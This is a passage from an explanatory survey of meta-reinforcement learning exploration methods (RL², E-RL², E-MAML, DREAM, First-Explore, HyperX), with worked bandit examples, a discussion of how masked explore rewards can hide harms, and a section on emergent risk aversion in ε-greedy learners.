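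While the agent is playing, nothing differs from RL². The network receives the rewards of explore episodes too, and can store them in its hidden state. The difference comes afterwards, when the training program computes the return that it credits to each step i:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^j\, r_j\, \chi_E(x_j)$$

Here x_j is the network's input at step j, and T is the last step of the trial. The indicator χ_E is 0 if step j is in an explore episode and 1 if it is in an exploit episode. Actions in explore episodes still receive credit, but only for rewards in later exploit episodes.

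In the two-arm bandit with two pulls, suppose the first pull is masked. If the agent starts with the unknown arm, its next input shows whether that arm is good. It can then earn 1 in the 30% of tasks where the arm is good and 0.5 in the others, an average of 0.65. Starting with the known arm reveals nothing, so the second pull earns 0.5. Starting with the unknown arm is therefore better by 0.15 under masked accounting. Cumulative accounting also counts the first pull's reward, which brings the totals to 0.95 for starting with the unknown arm and 1 for starting with the known arm, so the known arm is the better start.

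With n pulls, the advantage of trying the unknown arm under the mask is

$$0.15\,(n-1)$$

This is positive for every n of 2 or more. The 0.2 that the try costs has disappeared from the sum.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes the same mask as an option for training language-model search agents.

### Losses that the mask hides

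The advantage of 0.15(n − 1) doesn't depend on a bad arm's reward. Whether that reward is −10 or −1,000 on the masked pull, the network receives it as an input and can use it to avoid the arm afterwards, but it never counts toward a return. With the first pull masked, a possible loss of 1,000 therefore becomes acceptable at two pulls, compared with 4,670 under cumulative accounting.

Masking the rewards of more episodes can make the damage worse. If the designers mask the first three pulls, nothing in the objective discourages the agent from pulling a −10 arm three times, as long as it stops before the fourth. An agent trained on the sum of all rewards drops the arm after one bad result because a second would lower its score.

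Harm matters again only if it reduces later rewards that count. Suppose that pulling a bad arm breaks the machine with probability q, which ends the trial. If the agent tries the arm on the masked first pull, each later pull brings on average

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (1-q) \times 0.5 = 0.65 - 0.35\,q$$

The known arm gives a reward of 0.5, so trying the unknown arm is worthwhile if q, the chance that a bad arm breaks the machine, is below 3/7, or about 43%. Since the unknown arm is bad in 70% of tasks, the agent accepts up to a 30% chance of ending the trial on its first pull. The length of the trial doesn't matter, because a longer trial raises the possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

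Even then, the agent treats a broken machine only as a loss of later reward. The objective leaves out the cost of replacing the machine and any injury to someone standing next to it. Beck and colleagues note that a free exploration period lets the agent take more risks, but wastes training resources when those risks materialise. That waste may be acceptable in a simulator, but the trained policy takes the same risks after deployment. Designers who want harm in explore episodes to count have to penalise it outside the mask.

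### The second gradient term in E-MAML

Stadie and colleagues derived E-RL² by analogy with E-MAML, another algorithm in the same paper, and call E-RL² the less principled of the two. E-MAML extends model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in which the agent adapts to a task by changing its weights instead of storing what it finds in a hidden state. The agent plays some initial episodes, τ̄, with its starting weights θ. It then takes one or more gradient steps to increase its reward, and plays further episodes, τ, with the adapted weights θ′. Meta-training optimizes the starting weights so that these steps lead to good performance.

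The initial episodes influence the final reward because they determine θ′. Stadie and colleagues argued that directly optimising the usual objective leaves this influence out of account. They therefore averaged explicitly over the initial episodes that the starting policy might produce. Differentiating that average gives two terms, which they estimate from M samples:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} R(\tau^i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau^i) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} R(\tau^i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta}(\bar\tau^i)$$

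The left term, which comes from MAML, changes the starting weights so that the adapted policy repeats what brought high reward. The right term's multiplier is R(τ), the reward from the episodes after adaptation, so it makes an initial episode more likely if it led to a good adaptation, even if the initial episode itself lost 10 points, much as in E-RL².

E-RL² and E-MAML still differ in how they use early rewards. An E-RL² network can learn to use a bad early result in any way that helps later, whereas E-MAML always adapts by shifting its policy towards actions that earned more reward in the initial episodes.

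Stadie and colleagues expected the additional term to encourage exploration, the E in E-MAML, but cautioned that the validity of this interpretation "remains an open question". In *ProMP*, Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) gave a reason to doubt it. They showed that MAML's original formulation has the same objective and, with a correct gradient, also gives credit to the initial episodes. This credit favours episodes whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the later reward. E-MAML's term credits each initial episode in proportion to the later return, without accounting for how that episode changed the weights, which makes the credit noisier.

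Rothfuss and colleagues also found that the original MAML code computed the gradient incorrectly and gave no credit to early behaviour. If the MAML baseline in Stadie and colleagues' experiments had the same fault, part of E-MAML's advantage came from fixing it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar interpretation of the later analysis, in which E-MAML explores better than the original MAML implementation but has trouble crediting individual actions.

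### Krazy World and the mazes

To test both algorithms, Stadie and colleagues built Krazy World, a gridworld whose rules change from task to task. It has eight types of tile. Reaching a goal tile earns 1 point and doesn't end the episode, so the agent can go on to collect others. Death tiles end the episode. Ice makes the agent slide, locks need a key, teleporters move the agent elsewhere, and energy tiles keep it from running out of energy and getting stuck. The other two types are walls and normal tiles.

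The program can shuffle the tile colours and the controls, so that "down" might move the agent up. In the experiments, the agent saw only the tiles around it and had to learn what each colour meant by trial and error. People score 2.7 points on average, and a random agent scores about 0.05. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged 1.2 after 5 million training steps on each environment.

Stadie and colleagues set up 32 training environments and 64 test environments. After each weight update, they measured how well the agent adapted to the test environments. RL² and E-RL² agents first played three exploratory episodes, the same number as in training, and only the fourth and fifth episodes counted towards the reported score. MAML and E-MAML agents took one gradient step before being scored. They ran the whole process 64 times and averaged the results.

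E-RL² had the best final score in Krazy World, although its results varied most early in training. E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million steps, and E-RL² overtook it at about 14 million. MAML ended up close to E-MAML but took much longer. RL² did comparatively badly, and Stadie and colleagues saw that its agents consistently found one goal and then stopped exploring.

Cumulative accounting may explain this, because a known goal is a dependable source of reward in each new episode, while searching for others takes time and may end on a death tile. But Stadie and colleagues didn't calculate the best policy under the cumulative sum, so it is unclear whether RL² had learned the right strategy for its objective or training had got stuck on a poor one. The scoring also favoured E-RL², because the test excluded rewards from the first three episodes, as E-RL²'s training objective did.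 RL² had been trained to collect those rewards.

Three further measures give a more direct view of exploration in Krazy World:

- the share of tile types that the agent visited
- the number of times a death tile killed it
- the number of goals it reached

E-MAML was the most consistent at checking every type of tile, and RL² tended to reach fewer goals. Stadie and colleagues report that their two algorithms did better overall. They consider it ideal for an agent to visit a death tile exactly once, which is enough to learn what the tile does. An agent that never dies has explored too little by this standard. The standard is reasonable in a game where a death only ends the current episode, but it would be a poor one for a machine that can't be restarted.

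The mazes were 20 by 20 squares, with a penalty for hitting walls. E-RL² solved many of them, while RL² and E-MAML solved them only occasionally. MAML typically learned little beyond avoiding the walls. Stadie and colleagues suspect that the recurrent agents benefited from their memory, which matters more in a maze. E-RL² and RL² took much longer than MAML and E-MAML to discover the wall penalty. Masking rewards can't be the main reason for the delay, because RL² counts the penalty in every episode.

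### DREAM: a separate reward for exploring

With masking, the agent loses no counted reward by exploring, but it still has to learn that exploring is useful. The average of 0.65 for trying the unknown arm assumes that the agent acts on what it finds, which it doesn't do early in training. If it chooses an arm at random for the second pull, regardless of the first result, that pull averages 0.4 whichever arm it tried first, so the updates don't systematically favour exploring. While the agent rarely explores, it also has few chances to learn how to use the result.

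Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. Their algorithm, DREAM, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, each with its own reward. A trial has one exploration episode, followed by episodes that use what the agent found. Norman and Clune's First-Explore also separates exploration from exploitation.

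DREAM relies on the fact that designers know which training task is which and can give each one an identity number, μ. The exploitation policy doesn't have to wait for good exploration, because during training it receives an encoding of this number, z. The encoder and the exploitation policy train together to maximise

$$\text{expected return} - \lambda\, I(z;\mu)$$

where I(z; μ) measures how much z reveals about the task's identity and λ sets the penalty for revealing it. The penalty strips out details that don't help the agent earn reward. In the two-arm bandit, a thousand training tasks have a thousand numbers, but z needs to convey only whether the unknown arm is good.

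The exploration policy then learns to find out what z contains. A third network, the decoder q, tries to infer z from the exploration episode so far, and the policy's reward at each step is the improvement in that inference:

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log q(z \mid \tau_{:t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_{:t})\right] - c$$

Here τ_{:t} is the history up to step t, and c is a small per-step penalty that discourages unnecessary steps. A new task has no useful identity number, so the exploitation policy receives the decoder's estimate in place of z.

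With an ideal encoder and decoder, a first pull of the unknown arm earns 0.61 − c on average, where 0.61 is the uncertainty, in natural-logarithm units, about an arm that is good in 30% of tasks. The known arm earns −c because it reveals nothing. The exploration policy therefore has a reason to try the unknown arm even before the exploitation policy can use the result. A bad arm's payoff affects this reward only as evidence, so DREAM treats a loss of 10 in the exploration episode the same way E-RL² does.

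Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with E-RL² and other methods, averaging over three training runs. In one gridworld, four coloured buses lead to different places in different tasks, and grey buses lead nowhere useful. DREAM learned to ride the coloured buses during the exploration episode and ignore the grey ones. Without the penalty on z, it also wasted the episode on grey buses. E-RL² walked to its goal and scored no better than an agent that doesn't explore. In a cooking task, where the agent has to look inside fridges to learn where the ingredients are, E-RL² sometimes looked but earned 3.8 times less than DREAM.

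The last test was a simulated 3D room in which a sign gives the colour of the object to collect. Collecting the right object earns 1 point and collecting a wrong one loses 1. The sign is behind a barrier, and only DREAM learned to walk round and read it. E-RL² and the other methods that trained exploration and exploitation together avoided all the objects. An agent doesn't have to be risk-averse to behave this way. If the three colours are equally likely, an agent that hasn't read the sign loses a third of a point on average by guessing, so avoiding the objects maximises its expected reward. Reading the sign during E-RL²'s exploration episode would not have reduced the reward it was trained to maximise, so a penalty for exploring can't explain why it didn't learn to read it.

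*MAMBA* (2024) reports that DREAM learned no meaningful policy in a gridworld of connected rooms where four other methods succeeded. DREAM may have failed because its settings did not suit the new task.

Liu and colleagues also proved that optimising DREAM's two objectives maximises return in the exploitation episodes if the networks are expressive enough and the exploration episode is long enough. The proof assumes that tasks are ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always return to any state it has left. Liu and colleagues suggest that additional exploration episodes could replace this assumption, but that works only if each new episode starts with any earlier damage undone. If a robot breaks something irreplaceable while exploring a kitchen, neither condition holds.

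## How training can teach an agent not to explore

With three or more pulls in the two-arm bandit, trying the unknown arm raises expected total reward, but only if the agent acts on what it finds. At the start of training, the agent doesn't yet do this, and may find that the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 and then return to the known arm, or find that it gives 0 and pull it again. Exploring then lowers its expected total reward, so training on total reward can teach it to stop exploring before it has learned to use the results.

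Suppose that after one try, the agent picks the better arm with probability e on each later pull. If the unknown arm is good, the better choice pays 1 and the worse one 0.5. If it is bad, they pay 0.5 and 0. A later pull then brings on average

$$0.3\,[e + 0.5(1-e)] + 0.7 \times 0.5e = 0.15 + 0.5e$$

An agent that never explores gets 0.5 by repeating the known arm, which takes no memory. Exploring brings more than that on later pulls only when e exceeds 0.7. An untrained agent that picks at random has an e of 0.5 and gets 0.40. Including the 0.2 lost on the first pull, exploring changes the total over n pulls by

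$$(0.5e - 0.35)(n-1) - 0.2$$

| Chance of picking the better arm after a try | 3 pulls | 10 pulls | 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −1.10 | −10.10 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 14.65 |

Adding pulls to each trial to encourage exploring increases the reward an agent gains from exploring if it uses the results, but also increases the reward it loses if it doesn't. Masking the first pull's reward removes the 0.2 shortfall on that pull but not the shortfall on later pulls.

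An agent can reach an e of 0.7 without using any results by always pulling the known arm, which is the better one in 70% of tasks. It learns this habit easily because, at the start of training, each pull of the known arm earns 0.2 more on average than a pull of the other, whatever happened before. To benefit from exploring, the agent only has to learn to stay with the unknown arm after it pays 1. In a trial of 100 pulls, doing so on slightly more than 1% of the later pulls would make up for the average loss on the first pull. But the agent can learn this only from trials in which it tries the unknown arm and the arm is good. If it tries the arm in one trial out of 100, that leaves 3 useful trials in 1,000. Whether the agent ends up exploring therefore depends on whether it learns to use the results before it learns to stop trying the unknown arm.

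### The loop that ends exploration

Norman and Clune describe this failure for meta-reinforcement learning with cumulative accounting. They trace it to two properties of the tasks. The best policy has to give up immediate reward in order to explore, and exploring raises total reward only if the agent then exploits reliably. The two-arm bandit has both when n is at least 3. Tasks of this kind are called deceptive, because early in training the rewards point away from the best policy. The failure then takes four steps:

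1. The agent starts with random weights and can't reliably use what it learns about a task.
2. Because of the two properties, trials in which it explores earn less in total than trials in which it doesn't.
3. The updates therefore make exploring less likely.
4. Without exploring, the agent never gets the experience from which it could learn to exploit, so exploring stays unprofitable.

The result is a local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve even though a very different policy would be better.

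Norman and Clune overstate the problem's novelty when they call it previously unrecognised. Liu and colleagues had already described a very similar chicken-and-egg problem. They illustrated it with a task in which each episode is a single choice among several actions. One action in the exploration episode reveals which action will give a reward of 1 in the next episode. RL² at first gives the revealing action a low value, because the agent can't yet use what it reveals, so the agent tries it only by chance. It does learn, but only after many samples. Liu and colleagues proved that DREAM needs fewer samples by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

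In that example, the agent loses no reward by choosing the revealing action, so bad exploitation only delays learning. Norman and Clune add a penalty, so the reward discourages exploring. They also ran experiments that removed this penalty but left most of the task unchanged.

### First-Explore

Their remedy, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. The two take turns on the same task. The explore policy plays an episode, and the program adds a record of it to a history. The exploit policy reads the history and plays an episode, which the program leaves out of the history. Then the explore policy plays again with the longer history.

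The program tracks the highest exploit-episode return so far in the trial, starting from a baseline that the designers set. An exploit episode counts as good if its return is at least that high. An explore episode counts as good if the exploit episode immediately after it exceeds the highest return so far. Each policy then learns to imitate the actions from its own good episodes. In Norman and Clune's version, the two policies share all but the last layer of one transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

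This rule ignores the explore policy's own rewards. Suppose the baseline in the two-arm bandit is 0.5, so that a first explore pull counts as good only if the exploit pull after it gives a reward of 1. While the exploit policy still picks at random, that happens 15% of the time, whichever arm the explore policy pulled. Bad exploitation therefore gives the explore policy no guidance, but it doesn't push it towards the known arm. As the exploit policy learns to use the history, the share rises to 30% after a pull of the unknown arm and falls towards zero after a pull of the known arm, so training starts to favour exploring the unknown arm.

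Neither policy alone would earn a high total. After training, the program therefore tests combinations that explore for k episodes and exploit for the remaining n − k, and keeps the k with the highest total reward on new tasks. This step doesn't change any weights. The totals include the losses from exploring, but by then the exploit policy can make good use of the results. With a perfect exploit policy in the two-arm bandit, exploring once earns 0.3 + 0.65(n − 1), which is more than 0.5n when n is at least 3, the same threshold as for the Bayes-optimal agent.

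The other two methods that avoid penalizing the agent for exploring require designers to specify more before training. E-RL² needs a fixed number of explore episodes, and DREAM needs an identity number for every training task. Norman and Clune argue that these identity numbers also keep DREAM from benefiting from a curriculum, in which tasks get harder as the agent improves, because the network can't infer anything about a new task from its number. They did not include either method in their experiments, so it is not known whether First-Explore outperforms E-RL² or DREAM.

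### Three tests

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with three methods that train a single policy on cumulative reward: RL², VariBAD and HyperX. VariBAD gives its policy a learned estimate of the belief. HyperX adds novelty bonuses to VariBAD and reduces them to zero during training. The researchers trained each method five times per task family.

The first family is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has a mean reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds random noise. An unexplored arm gives 0 on average, but the best of the nine usually gives well over 1. In the control version, the fixed arm gives 0, so trying an unexplored arm doesn't lower the expected reward.

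In the deceptive version, four of the five RL² runs learned to pull the fixed arm every time and scored exactly 50. The average was 56.1, so the fifth must have scored about 80. First-Explore averaged 127.7, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling and 116.8 for UCB, and its reward per pull jumped from near zero to near the optimum after about ten pulls. With the fixed arm at 0, RL² averaged 117.9, so raising only that arm's payoff cut its score by more than half.

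This comparison is the clearest evidence for the failure. The deceptive version never gives less reward than the control for the same choices, so an agent that kept its policy from the control would have scored at least as well. Norman and Clune also tuned RL² separately for each version and trained it for twice as many hours as First-Explore. However, the comparison covers only RL². VariBAD and HyperX did too badly even in the control version to be informative, perhaps because their designers built them for a small number of possible tasks.

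The second family, Dark Treasure Rooms, is a 9-by-9 grid with eight hidden objects. The agent sees only its own coordinates, and each episode lasts nine steps. Each object's reward is drawn uniformly between ρ and 2, and the agent can collect it once per episode by stepping on the object. In the deceptive version, ρ is −4, so a new object gives −1 on average. On average, a third of the objects have positive rewards, with a mean of 1, so revisiting only those recovers 1/3 per object found in each later episode. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only if the agent exploits what it finds correctly in more than three of the remaining episodes, of which there are at most nine.

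First-Explore explored for two episodes before exploiting and scored 2.0 over ten episodes. A policy that searches perfectly in the first episode and then only exploits would score at most 1.78, so the second exploring episode produced a net gain. RL² and VariBAD rarely moved and scored 0.2. HyperX moved more, mostly into cells it had already visited, and scored −0.2.

In the control, where ρ was 0 and no object did harm, all four methods scored well, although First-Explore still scored highest. The control lasted six episodes instead of ten, but fewer episodes should make exploring less attractive, so this difference can't explain why the other methods explored more there.

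Norman and Clune also tried milder penalties. With ρ at about −2.8, a find produces a net gain if the agent makes slightly more than one correct revisit in nine. The other methods still scored only between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore. Even that revisit rate is hard for an untrained agent to reach, because an agent that wanders for nine steps will rarely return to a particular cell, and it has no single action, like pulling an arm, that repeats a success. The reliability a task requires should therefore be compared with what an untrained agent achieves by luck.

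In the third family, Ray Maze, the agent moves through a randomly generated maze using 15 distance readings. It can see three goal locations but can't tell whether they are good. Each has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1, and only the first one the agent reaches in an episode counts. A trial has four episodes. Visiting a new goal in the first episode yields −0.4 on average in that episode and 0.3 in each of the three later ones, or 0.5 in total. If that goal is bad, trying another in the second episode adds 0.2 on average, but a third try would lose 0.1. The best possible policy therefore averages at most 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64 per trial.

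First-Explore averaged 0.47. RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot and scored exactly 0 in every run. Four of the five HyperX runs stayed near zero, and one did modestly better.

| Task family | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0 (control) | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure Rooms, ρ = −4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
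| Treasure Rooms, ρ = 0 (control) | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

Ray Maze has no control version, so its results don't show whether the agent turns on the spot because exploring loses reward or because the maze is hard to navigate. An agent that can't find its way back to a good goal has no reason to look for one.

### Why a fading bonus may not help

A novelty bonus seems a natural remedy because it rewards the agent for exploring while it is still bad at exploiting. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) presented HyperX, a method designed for tasks with rare rewards. They also warned that existing methods can fail if exploring is penalised in the short term. HyperX uses two bonuses. The first rewards unfamiliar combinations of a state and a belief. To measure unfamiliarity,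 the program trains one network to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is less accurate for combinations the agent has rarely met, so the size of its error is used as the bonus. The second bonus rewards the agent for reaching places where VariBAD's model of the task predicts badly.

In the two-arm bandit with ten pulls, an untrained agent earns 1.1 fewer points in total if it explores. A bonus of more than 1.1 points for trying the unknown arm would keep it exploring for the time being. When the bonus reaches zero, the agent keeps exploring only if its chance of picking the better arm has by then risen above about 0.74. Otherwise the ordinary reward trains it to stop.

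Norman and Clune saw something like this in the Treasure Rooms. HyperX's score rose slowly throughout training because the agent moved less and less as the bonus shrank. They repeated the training with one run ten times as long and another a tenth as long, and each time the score followed the same course and ended just below zero.

A bonus can also interfere with learning to exploit, because exploiting usually means returning to a familiar place, where a novelty bonus is small. Zintgraf and colleagues report that early in training, their agent came to a treasure and walked past it.

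In a task called Treasure Mountain, HyperX eventually learned to explore despite a higher penalty. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle around a mountain. The agent can walk round the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb the mountain, see where the treasure is and go straight there. Climbing incurs a higher penalty per step and helps only if the agent remembers what it saw. All ten HyperX runs learned to climb, while VariBAD and RL² always learned to search the circle.

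The bonus for bad predictions was high at the summit, where the agent could see the treasure's location. Midway through training, the agent climbed up and stayed there, and its reward fell. Staying there gave it plenty of experience of seeing the location, so it could learn to use that information before the bonus ran out. With only the bonus for unfamiliar combinations, the agent learned to search the circle instead, and with only the bonus for bad predictions, it learned to climb about 70% of the time. A fading bonus can therefore overcome a deceptive task if it draws the agent to the right information for long enough. But this doesn't work reliably, and designers may not know in advance where that information is.

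Better beliefs don't remove the problem either. Zintgraf and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that has to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. It receives no reward for speed until it is some distance from the start, and until then it is penalised slightly for moving. With the exact belief about the direction supplied at every step, an agent trained without a bonus scored −3, and one trained with a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief scored 824. The first agent's belief would have correctly accounted for any reward, but the agent never learned to go far enough to receive one. VariBAD supplies only an estimate of the belief, so its failure in the Treasure Rooms is unsurprising.

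### How general the failure is

Norman and Clune write that the failure occurs regardless of how long training lasts. Their evidence is that scores stopped improving, and the longer HyperX run. They stopped the other methods after 10 hours in both the grid and the maze, but ran First-Explore for 50 hours in the grid and 75 in the maze. A flat score is a reason to stop, but it doesn't prove that more training would have made no difference. In Liu and colleagues' example, RL² also learned little for a long time before it improved quickly.

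Some agents trained on cumulative reward learn to give up reward for information. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, the uncertain arm lost 1 per pull on average, yet RL² agents explored it across most of the range where exploring was the better choice in theory. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to start with an eleventh arm that gave less reward than a blind guess would on average. But in that task, an agent can benefit from exploring even if it uses the information poorly. After pulling the eleventh arm, it needs to hit the target on only about 15% of its later pulls to do better than guessing throughout, and guessing would hit the target 10% of the time. An entropy bonus also kept Wang and colleagues' agent exploring early in training.

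The two properties therefore make the failure possible but not certain. Whether it occurs also depends on how far the required skill exceeds what the agent can do by chance, and on how long something else keeps the agent exploring. The RL² run that scored about 80 in the deceptive bandit suggests that luck in a single training run matters too. There seems to be no independent replication of these experiments yet. With only five runs per method, the share of runs that get stuck is uncertain.

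Language models might be less prone to the failure because they don't start from random weights. A model that can read a record of failed attempts and try something else is already past the first of the four steps. Jiang and colleagues trained such a model on discounted reward over three episodes, and it learned to explore. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a model called ORBIT failed twice to get through a maze, then reviewed its failures and chose different moves in the third episode. Its training objective covered several episodes but contained no instruction to reflect.

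Neither result comes from a deceptive task. Jiang and colleagues used tasks that end in success or failure, where an agent that would have failed anyway loses little by trying something new. Rentschler and Roberts' experiments don't test whether training can teach an agent not to explore, because their agent learned from records of random actions and so couldn't stop exploring during training. A suitable test would give a language model a safe option with a decent payoff and alternatives that are worse on average, as in the bandit with one fixed arm.

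### Other remedies and the limits of First-Explore

Another way to break the loop is to make the agent better at exploiting from the start. In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm inside each trial and give the RL² network its estimates of each action's value, along with counts of how often the agent has tried each action. In the two-arm bandit, a network with accurate estimates would only have to learn to pick the arm with the higher estimate, which is easier than working out the better arm from a history of pulls. Bhatia and colleagues aimed to improve performance in long trials and on unfamiliar tasks, so experiments would be needed to show whether RL³ also escapes a deceptive task.

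Designers could also start training on tasks where the fixed arm's reward is 0, since RL² learned to explore in that case, and raise the reward gradually once the agent reliably uses what it learns from exploring.

Some work on training language models to reason also separates the explorer from the final policy. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) gives one model, the explorer, a bonus for novel solutions and trains a second model, the student, on the explorer's solutions after filtering out the failed ones. The student never receives the bonus. A model trained on a novelty bonus can lose knowledge that the reward doesn't check, and the separation addresses this problem, which is different from the one First-Explore addresses. Both methods use the idea that the policy that explores need not be the one that performs well.

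One limitation of First-Explore is that it switches from exploring to exploiting after the same number of episodes in every task. In Ray Maze, the best policy explores a second time only if the first goal was bad. A policy that always explores exactly once can't average more than 0.5, so First-Explore's 0.47 would be close to the maximum for one exploring episode. Norman and Clune suggest training a classifier to decide when to switch. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes a bandit agent whose exploration policy can choose a stopping action. The agent then spends the rest of the trial pulling the arm that a second network predicts is best.

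The explore policy is also short-sighted, because it gets credit only for the next exploit episode. Norman and Clune illustrate this with someone who has four days to explore a plain and must start from its centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as any other route, but the explorer has to cross that ground again on later days. Exploring one quarter of the plain each day covers just as much on the first day and avoids the overlap. Credit for the next episode alone gives the policy no incentive to choose the quarters. Crediting explore episodes for all later exploit episodes could correct this, but it would make it harder to tell which explore episode had helped.

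Norman and Clune do not claim that First-Explore trains efficiently, and long histories need a lot of computing power. They also warn that the explore policy can be unsafe because it ignores penalties it incurs while exploring.

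## Risk aversion that nobody designed

A learner can come to avoid a variable option even if its objective counts only average reward and exploring carries no penalty. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between an arm that always pays 0 and an arm that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. It starts with the variable arm, records that arm's average payoff, and keeps pulling it unless the average falls below zero. If the first pull gives −1, the learner switches to the sure arm permanently, and its estimate for the variable arm stays at −1, below the true mean of 0. If the first pull gives 1, the learner keeps pulling the variable arm, and later pulls bring its overestimate down towards the true mean.

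By the tenth pull, 75% of such learners have left the variable arm for good, and by the hundredth, 92% have. Leaving does not lower their expected reward here, because both arms have a mean of 0. But if the variable arm pays 1 on 60% of pulls and −1 on the rest, its mean is 0.2, and two thirds of these learners still abandon it permanently.

### Occasional random tries don't remove the bias

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved a similar result for ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the highest average so far but sometimes picks at random, and so occasionally returns to rejected arms. With two arms and an ε of 0.1, it pulls the variable arm 95% of the time while that arm looks better and 5% of the time while it looks worse. It therefore gets new evidence about the arm 19 times as fast when its estimate is too high as when it is too low,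 so low estimates last longer. In the long run, the estimate is above zero only about 19% of the time.

The theorem covers a choice between a sure option and variable options whose payoffs are spread symmetrically around the same mean. It also holds for the even chance of 1 or −1. The exploration rate must fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the number of random tries grows without limit. Under these conditions, the probability that ε-greedy picks the sure option approaches 1. In simulations, ε-greedy also settled on the sure option when the payoffs were asymmetric. When no option was sure, it favoured the less variable ones but didn't choose them exclusively.

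The same conditions on the exploration rate guarantee that ε-greedy eventually finds the option with the highest mean, so the bias is permanent only between options with equal means. But it can take a long time to fade: in one simulation where the variable option had the higher mean, the algorithm still chose the sure one more than half the time after 1,000 steps. Haupt and Narayanan give the example of a lender whose algorithm rejects applicants with variable credit histories, even though they are as likely to repay as others.

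They define risk aversion by an algorithm's long-run choices, and by that definition ε-greedy is risk-averse. It avoids the variable arm because its estimate of that arm is too low. It doesn't track variance, and it doesn't favor either of two arms with the same recorded average. By the stricter definition, which requires known odds, it isn't risk-averse.

### Two corrections

*Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), a later version of the paper, analyses two ways to make ε-greedy risk-neutral. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability of the choice that produced it, which gives more weight to payoffs from arms the algorithm was unlikely to choose. With ε at 0.1, a payoff from the arm that looks worse is multiplied by 4.5, and a payoff from the arm that looks better by about 1. The algorithm still chooses the arm that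 looks worse 19 times less often, but each payoff from it now moves the total √19 times as far, which makes the variance per step equal on both sides of zero.

Dividing by the probability itself would make the estimate unbiased, but in a simulation it made the algorithm prefer the variable arm. An algorithm's choices can therefore be biased even when its estimates are not.

The other correction adds a bonus for arms that the algorithm has rarely pulled:

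$$\text{value of arm } a = \text{average payoff} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

Here t is the number of steps so far, N_a is the number of times the algorithm has pulled arm a, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. With ρ = 1 and 1,000 steps, an arm with 10 pulls gets a bonus of 0.83, and an arm with 500 pulls gets 0.12. The algorithm therefore retries arms whose early rewards were low by chance.

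| Value that the algorithm gives an arm | Long-run choice between arms with equal means |
|---|---|
| Average payoff | Sure arm |
| Payoffs divided by the square root of the choice probability | No preference, with two arms and enough exploration |
| Payoffs divided by the choice probability | Variable arm |
| Average payoff plus a bonus | No preference, if the bonus is large enough |

In simulations, reweighting failed when exploration fell too quickly or when there was a third, clearly worse arm. The bonus works with any number of tied arms, but a ρ of 0.02 was too small to remove the bias. Where mistakes do damage, the bonus also has the drawback of sending the algorithm back to an arm that has already caused harm.

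### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, had already described this asymmetry in people and organisations, and called it the hot stove effect. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* illustrates it with a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may never approach another one, even a cold one. Denrell and March argue that apparent risk aversion or resistance to change can result from repeating whatever has worked, which biases learners against both risky and new options. Slower or less precise learning, or less reliable memory, weakens this bias but also makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad.

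Sampling an option less after bad results can bias a learner against it, even if the learner never avoids it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An initial average of 1 shrinks to 1/6 on average, because ten new samples dilute it, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows to −0.705.

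Learners who average their payoffs ignore how little evidence they have, so Denrell repeated the analysis with Bayesian learners. The true mean of each learner's option is drawn from a normal distribution centered on 0. The learners' beliefs are correct on average, but most learners are still too pessimistic. Half of the options have a negative mean, yet 53.4% of learners come to believe that theirs does, and 57.7% do if the payoffs are noisier. The average belief stays at 0 because the optimistic learners have more evidence, which lets their beliefs move further from 0.

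### Simulated bees

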